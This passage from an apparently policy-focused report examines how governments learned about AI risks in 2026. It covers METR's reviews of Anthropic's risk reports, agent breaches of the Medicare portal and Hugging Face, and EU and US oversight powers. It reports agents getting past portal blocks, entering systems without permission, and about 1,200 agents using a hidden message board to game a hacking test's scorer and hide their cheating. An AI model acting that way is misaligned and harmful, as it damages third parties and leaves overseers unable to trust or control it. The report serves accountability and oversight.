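Crossing the threshold would not have made the July models catastrophically dangerous, and METR agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk. An official reading the public report would have reached much the same conclusion as METR about whether those models were dangerous, but would have had a poorer idea of how quickly that conclusion might change.

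### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public version lacks METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, and some of its more detailed estimates.

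METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". This limitation is serious because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to fit it together, and another team with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He shared many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the group's work harder to check. But he said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic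 had made the right call, though it was still weighing the arguments, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

The argument that disclosure would give competitors a roadmap is strong for training methods. It is weaker for an overall estimate of the speed-up, although a breakdown by stage of training could show competitors where to look. Neither of McCandlish's reasons would justify withholding the full report from an official who could read it in confidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of access, and he wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

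People on opposite sides of the debate about AI progress found the published evidence too thin. A sceptic of runaway acceleration, quoted in Mother Jones, wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who fears it, also called for more and better evidence.

### When reviewers confirmed the company's case

METR's earlier reviews were often more favourable. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. It found Anthropic's redactions small, clearly marked and justified. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic over whether Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctively", without writing down reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR thought this unlikely, and the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence that the risk was very low.

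That review also improved the public report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of these were new, but Anthropic had addressed many of the original problems before publication, so the final counts understate the review's effect. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added some information about how it had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between models.

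METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, was again fairly positive. METR saw the unredacted report and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places.

Hands-on access produced less reassuring results that month. According to METR's *Updates* page, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who only reads documents is unlikely to find such flaws.

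The first clear disagreement over automated research came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed that section of Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to earlier research on how badly people judge such things. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The acceleration METR described in November was mostly of this kind, with AI assisting people rather than replacing them.

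METR drew on some non-public evidence for the May review. But several of its objections concerned Anthropic's reasoning and survey design, and a regulator with capable staff could raise similar objections if companies published enough about their methods. Access mattered much more for finding out how fast research was going.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published the same month, covered more companies. It examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside their developers' control. The assessment period ran from February 16 to March 16. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

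Anthropic's heavy redactions in November therefore departed from earlier practice. The most likely reason is that it is hard to explain why training is getting faster without giving away valuable methods. It is much easier to explain why a model probably isn't sabotaging its developer, because a reviewer can do so without revealing much about how the developer trains it. If that is right, the public will keep getting the least evidence about the pace of AI research, even from companies that are open about other risks.

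### What a reader of public documents would have believed

In its 186-page August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low and disclosed an unreleased model that it had no plans to ship. It also admitted that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In his August article *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called the report a moderately positive sign, assuming Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst, which readers of the public version cannot check.

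The official would have believed that AI was speeding up research substantially but less than twofold, and that Anthropic was becoming less sure of its measurements. Later documents came closer to METR's figure of 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and its card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. The gap between those numbers and METR's is modest, but before November the official would have had only Anthropic's word for them.

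Experts drew different conclusions from the public record. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold gain in the effective speed of Anthropic's staff very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's result, which he thought followed from what the companies had been saying.

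METR's team knew the public evidence as well as almost anyone and had not expected a substantial acceleration. Most of them changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence. This shift is a better sign of what access added than the difference between 1.7 and 1.9, although outsiders can't check whether the internal evidence justified it.

The information also arrived late. METR's correction appeared twelve weeks after the public report and sixteen weeks after the July 15 cut-off. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more models. A regulator that waited for the published review would have learned how fast research was going in July only after newer models had started helping with the work.

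### What Anthropic's case says about other companies

METR's result may not apply to Anthropic's competitors. In November, OpenAI published research on how AI was affecting the company's progress. According to Mother Jones, it found only a small increase in the rate at which OpenAI's models were improving, on a measure similar to METR's main one. Mother Jones considered OpenAI's data richer than what METR had been able to publish. The different results may reflect a real difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, or a difference between METR's and OpenAI's methods. OpenAI produced its figure itself, and METR's list of publications up to November 5 includes no similar assessment of OpenAI, Google or Meta.

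Findings about a company that agreed to be examined are weak evidence about companies that haven't. Companies that expect an embarrassing result have more reason to refuse, so the volunteers may look better than the rest. However, Anthropic may have had an unusually large speed-up to report. METR's findings don't show whether other companies' public statements are more or less accurate than Anthropic's. They do show that a company can publish a long and often candid report and still leave readers with too low an estimate of its speed-up. METR caught this because it could read the private version. If another developer has described its progress in the same way, nobody outside that company can tell.

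## How did governments learn of the incidents of 2026?

Governments learned of the incidents mainly from the companies involved, and often months later. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. One OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and the Australian government heard nothing from OpenAI for 83 days. The attack on Hugging Face became known within days because Hugging Face noticed it.

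### Five cases and their dates

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Medicare dates from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face dates in its technical report of August 26. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

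Google and Meta may have gone public before the dates in the table, which are the dates of news articles that mention their disclosures. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026), published on August 26, mentioned Meta's disclosure. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), published on September 24, mentioned Google's.

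| Systems entered | When it happened | Developer found out | Government or public told | Who revealed it | Model's status | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | Government September 10; public September 24 | OpenAI to the government; the prime minister to the public | Unreleased, under test | 83 days to the government, 97 to the public |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | Attack July 16; OpenAI's role July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Internal prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, both under test | 5 days and 10 days from the start |
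| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Not stated | July 30 | Anthropic | Under test | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Not stated | By September 24 | Google | Not stated | At most 146 days |
| One company (Meta) | Not stated | Not stated | By August 26 | Meta | Under test before release | Unknown |

The email came 83 days after the Medicare breach, using Australian dates for both. Some accounts imply a delay of 84 days because they use the American date for the breach, June 18, and the Australian date for the email.

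Much of the difference between the two OpenAI cases comes from whether the victim detected the breach. Hugging Face's security team detected the attack and published a notice about it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Australian government systems did not detect the Medicare breach. OpenAI agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might not have been discovered without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

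### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent, which was running inside the company without the safeguards that public models usually have, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, then got past the blocks on the Medicare portal. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

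The 97 days between the breach and the public announcement divide as follows.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 at most | Nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 at least | OpenAI |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | OpenAI and, once it had read the email, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 19 to 24 | 5 | The prime minister's office as well |

The first two figures are limits because OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company may have found it a few days earlier.

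OpenAI had opportunities to tell the government during those 29 days. It published its Hugging Face report two weeks after documenting the Medicare breach. In early September, Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the government got no formal notice until a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

OpenAI eventually emailed the agency at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, using an address where the public reports security flaws. The agency found the email the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox and took until September 15 to confirm the flaw. News of the breach then took several more days to reach the prime minister's office, a delay OpenAI did not cause.

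The government's first public account also played down part of what had happened. Marles said in September that the agent's dealings with three other websites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the timeline that Information Age later drew from the tabled documents includes the agent's failed attempt to get the Institute's non-public data.

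Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He added that the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete, and that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

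Members of the inquiry asked why nobody had contacted a minister. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary disclosures. He told the committee that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, and that the week before it had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

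Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. Orr's statement, like Kwon's figure of 48 hours, is a company's account of its own records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

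On July 5, staff discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and told its supplier about the security flaw the next day. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

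Hugging Face published its notice on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's staff found evidence that the company's own agents were involved only after another alert, on July 19. The company told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21, eight weeks after the internal team's observations in May.

American officials then had to ask OpenAI for more information. Fifteen states demanded it, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI (2026) describes it as an internal research prototype that it never intended for public release. The difference matters to regulators because a rule that takes effect when a company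 releases a model would never have applied to this one.

### METR's investigation and its terms

Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR's report was 91 pages, more than twice as long as OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

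The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat on the hacking test. The attack grew out of this cheating, and about 700 agents joined it. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the most common reason agents gave was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. The agents tried to hide their cheating from that system but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An official would have struggled to learn any of this from the damage at Hugging Face, because the evidence was in the agents' reasoning.

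METR took no payment, but its agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation. The investigators could study only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack, and almost all their data covered July 7 to 13. They could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May and June, which are the most important evidence on whether the company should have noticed sooner.

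The investigators also couldn't query the prototype, which accounted for roughly 95% of the activity. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. Much of the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, an AI agent helping with the analysis failed to describe another agent's behaviour plainly as malicious and deceptive.

Readers on the forum LessWrong criticised these terms in comments on a post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One objected that the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions and could not investigate whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Another argued that OpenAI had too much control over the report for anyone to call it independent, and that the law should require such investigations after serious incidents. A third gave OpenAI credit for allowing the two extra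 visits.

The investigation explained the agents' behaviour to governments much better than OpenAI's initial announcement had. But it did little to help them judge OpenAI's conduct, because the agreement excluded that subject.

### Why the notices came late

A developer can fail to notice an incident, or notice it and not report it, and the law may not require a report. All three happened in the Medicare case. OpenAI found the breach only after Hugging Face had prompted it to search the records of billions of test and training runs. That delay accounts for up to 54 of the 83 days. OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days without telling Australia.

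Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reported in November that companies were still entirely free to decide whether to disclose breaches like the one by OpenAI's agent. On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting within a fixed time. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a reporting requirement.

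A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the Medicare delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 48 hours of documenting the breach, Australia would have heard by August 14, still eight weeks after it happened. Better monitoring could have removed the rest of the delay. The later New South Wales case suggests that a company can report quickly when its staff are alerted immediately, but OpenAI was under intense public pressure by then, so the case doesn't show that companies would report as quickly without that pressure.

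Whether the breach was illegal is less clear. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the Australian Federal Police said only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised computer access before writing new ones.

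The Hugging Face delay had a different cause. OpenAI's staff had noticed earlier misbehaviour but misjudged its importance. The company reported the attack promptly once it had made the connection, so a deadline that started then would have changed almost nothing. A reporting law would have helped only if it had covered the events of May, June and early July, when the known damage was mostly inside OpenAI. A law that broad would also produce many reports about minor faults.

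Separating the delays in the other cases into time before and after discovery would require knowing when the developers found out. Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Meta went public in the following weeks. The timing suggests that one public scandal led several companies to search their records or publish what they already knew.

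### Could a pre-release audit have caught them?

An audit before release could have prevented few of these incidents, if any. In at least four of the five cases, the agents entered the outside systems during testing. An audit shortly before launch would have come too late to stop them, and the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception. In June, a few weeks before the attack, METR found that Sol, one of the two models, cheated unusually often, which was a relevant warning. But its evaluation did not examine the setting in which hundreds of agents later worked together.

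A good audit of the finished product might even have been reassuring. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also found that its automated review system for products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. It had switched such protections off to measure the models' full hacking ability, so the models were most dangerous in a configuration that no customer would use.

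Auditors could have caught more by examining the testing itself. Anthropic's incidents happened in misconfigured evaluations, and an auditor who checked the configuration beforehand might have spotted the mistake. At OpenAI, an auditor on site in June with access to security alerts could have asked why staff let the hacking test continue.

An auditor who reviewed OpenAI's incident records during the launch of GPT-6 Astra could also have found the Medicare breach. OpenAI released the model on September 3, three weeks after documenting the breach and a week before telling Australia. The auditor would still have needed the right to report it. Outsiders who could only test the model, such as SecureBio, had no way to find the breach.

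METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would fill part of the gap. A METR report in the spring had documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at major AI companies, so governments had public evidence of a general problem before the summer, though they didn't know about the particular breaches.

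### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued the company on November 16. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found.

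The figure remains an allegation about what OpenAI said. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that it refers to cases the company itself reported, not to 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Losing control of an agent could mean anything from a blocked attempt to reach the internet to an attack on another company, and press accounts of the complaint don't give a breakdown. In July, OpenAI had publicly reported "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials on other services. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the July one covered a narrower category and came early in OpenAI's review.

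In its lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct created a public nuisance. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

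OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would keep doing so.

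Pusateri has a point that other developers have had similar incidents, but whether OpenAI misled people about its own, as alleged, will depend on what it knew when it made each statement. No court has ruled on either claim.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged cases as one violation, each defendant would owe only about $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. The court order would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

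If the allegation is accurate, California obtained an incident count that appeared in neither OpenAI's public reports nor METR's investigation. But the count came from OpenAI, and the attorney general received it only after the Hugging Face attack gave him a reason to investigate.

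## What can regulators find out for themselves?

The European Commission can find out the most. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to demand documents from developers, test their models, enter their internal systems and keep a model off the EU market. By early December it had only asked questions. California receives regular reports from developers but can't test their models. The British and American testing institutes can examine a model only if its developer agrees. The Trump administration nevertheless held back two releases in June without any published rules for doing so.

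### The European Union

The amended AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine them until August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

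The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

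Most leading developers have chosen to meet these duties by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. Signatories send the Commission their safety framework and a report on each new model, covering its risks, test results and safeguards. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer can send an interim version and finish the full one within 15 working days.

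The Commission receives these reports without redactions, except any that national security law requires. This fuller access could close the gap METR found between Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed-up, as long as developers include their private estimates in the reports.

The code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model, with two exceptions. Developers can skip this step if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none.

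Both exceptions leave a lot to the developer's judgment. A developer might claim that a model is safe enough to skip outside evaluation, using an argument like Anthropic's that Claude Opus 5 was no more dangerous than Claude Fable 5. It could also plausibly claim that it searched for evaluators and failed to find any, since only a few hundred people do this work full-time. The Commission can challenge either claim, but only after reading the report, and by then the model may already be on sale.

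The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can test a model itself. The Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information gathered from the developer is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

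The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, gives regulators broad rights of access. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission is doing with the model. METR has close to employee-level access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic offered it.

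These access rules cover the model and the systems around it but don't mention interviews with staff. This is a weakness, because employees often have the best evidence of whether a company follows its own policy. The AI Office has launched a secure whistleblowing tool, which may help if employees know about it and trust it.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models on its behalf. In judging their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with a developer in the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it could count against METR and Apollo Research, which both have current agreements with developers and are among the few organisations with the necessary experience.

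The Commission can also stop a release. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

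### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission sent its first information requests in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, while more than 30 other companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data.

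The AI Office probably sent the requests on August 24. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he is likely to know because he represents developers in their dealings with the office. Mondaq gives August 29, which fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced the requests on LinkedIn.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under another part of the Act, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for failing to answer or for giving misleading information. Mondaq therefore calls the requests legally binding.

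OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On October 9, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

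On November 6, the Commission sent the two companies further questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack 108 days earlier. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Regulators can't get that information by requesting it from the companies.

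The Commission may next open formal proceedings against both companies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was planning to do so in December or January, but a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission had not announced any model tests, restrictions or fines under these powers. In September it was still building secure facilities to run its own tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

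### Does the Act cover models in testing?

Lawyers quoted in coverage of the Commission's inquiry doubt that it can cover the summer's incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack fits that description well, since OpenAI never intended to release it. In August, Stan reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but the exemption makes that doubtful for a model still in development.

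The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models in Europe. If their testing practices let agents escape, the Commission could reasonably treat this as a failure to manage the risks of developing those products. Bloomberg's sources described a similar argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

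This argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which became a product, than for the prototype. No court has decided the question. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's extensive powers begin only when a company puts a model on the market. In at least four of the five incidents, the agents escaped during testing.

### The US federal government

The United States has no federal law written for frontier AI that requires developers to report dangers or incidents, hand over documents, or submit their models for testing. The government learns about models mainly through a small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI).

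By May 2026, the centre had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) pointed out that the centre focused on national security, especially hacking and biological weapons, and called itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She argued that a review without consequences wasn't meaningful oversight.

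A month later, government review did have consequences. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an opinion piece written in June, reports that President Trump signed an executive order that month setting up a testing programme for frontier models, which the order described as voluntary. It says that the administration soon afterwards revoked public access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

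It argued that the order had in effect created a licensing system, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. The testing programme was classified, so any eventual standard might stay secret. It warned that every request for a public release might be refused until a standard existed.

He is well informed but has interests on both sides. He worked in Trump's White House and contributed to its AI strategy, and he opens the piece by saying it doesn't represent the official or unofficial view of OpenAI, one of the two companies affected. He also thinks the security concerns are legitimate. Both companies have released more capable models since then, so his prediction of a lasting block was too pessimistic. The episode still shows that Washington could delay a release in practice, but officials haven't published their reasons, so it's unclear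 whether they had good evidence about the models.

The centre's condition gives some cause for doubt. According to Hyperdimensional, officials fired its new director within days of hiring him, and staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring, unable even to talk to other agencies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, supports the claim about the director and adds that his replacement resigned after a few months and that the centre still had no permanent head in November.

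The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress started asking why. Officials may still be learning a lot from tests, but other regulators and the public can no longer see the results.

The White House has been taking closer control of the centre. In October it planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

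Some of the centre's work continues. In October, the company Scale released a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test could be useful because developers often neglect chemistry. In June, a House committee also advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

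The White House Accord gives officials no new right to information. The companies that signed it have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027, to review whether they are complying, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). As of November, the administration hadn't explained how it would check compliance.

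### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

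They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless a company sets another reasonable schedule. No other authority covered here has such a clear right to regular information about internal use. But the companies write the summaries, and SB 53 doesn't entitle the state to the underlying logs.

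SB 53 gives California no power to test a model or block its release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be the state's best chance of learning what a company has left out.

California can also investigate using general legal powers, which can reach documents that SB 53 doesn't cover. The attorney general used these powers to subpoena and sue OpenAI. But they are most useful once someone already suspects a problem.

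New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state can't use it to gather information before then. The Act builds on California's approach, adding a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It doesn't give the state power to test models or approve releases. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

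### What counts as an incident?

Deadlines for reporting incidents differ widely. The European deadlines below come from the code of practice; the AI Act only requires reports "without undue delay".

| Authority | What has happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| European Commission | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
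| European Commission | Death of a person | 10 days |
| European Commission | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| US federal government; United Kingdom | No deadline specific to frontier AI | None |

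The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

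Under that definition, OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report a breach like the one at Medicare, even if the portal had belonged to California. Nobody was hurt, and the agent obtained only aggregate statistics and file names. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because agents tried to hide their cheating from the scoring system during a test of hacking ability. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

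The European code covers cyberattacks more directly. If the AI Act applied and the Medicare portal had been European, a five-day deadline would have required a report by August 17 at the latest, more than three weeks before OpenAI told Australia.

### The United Kingdom

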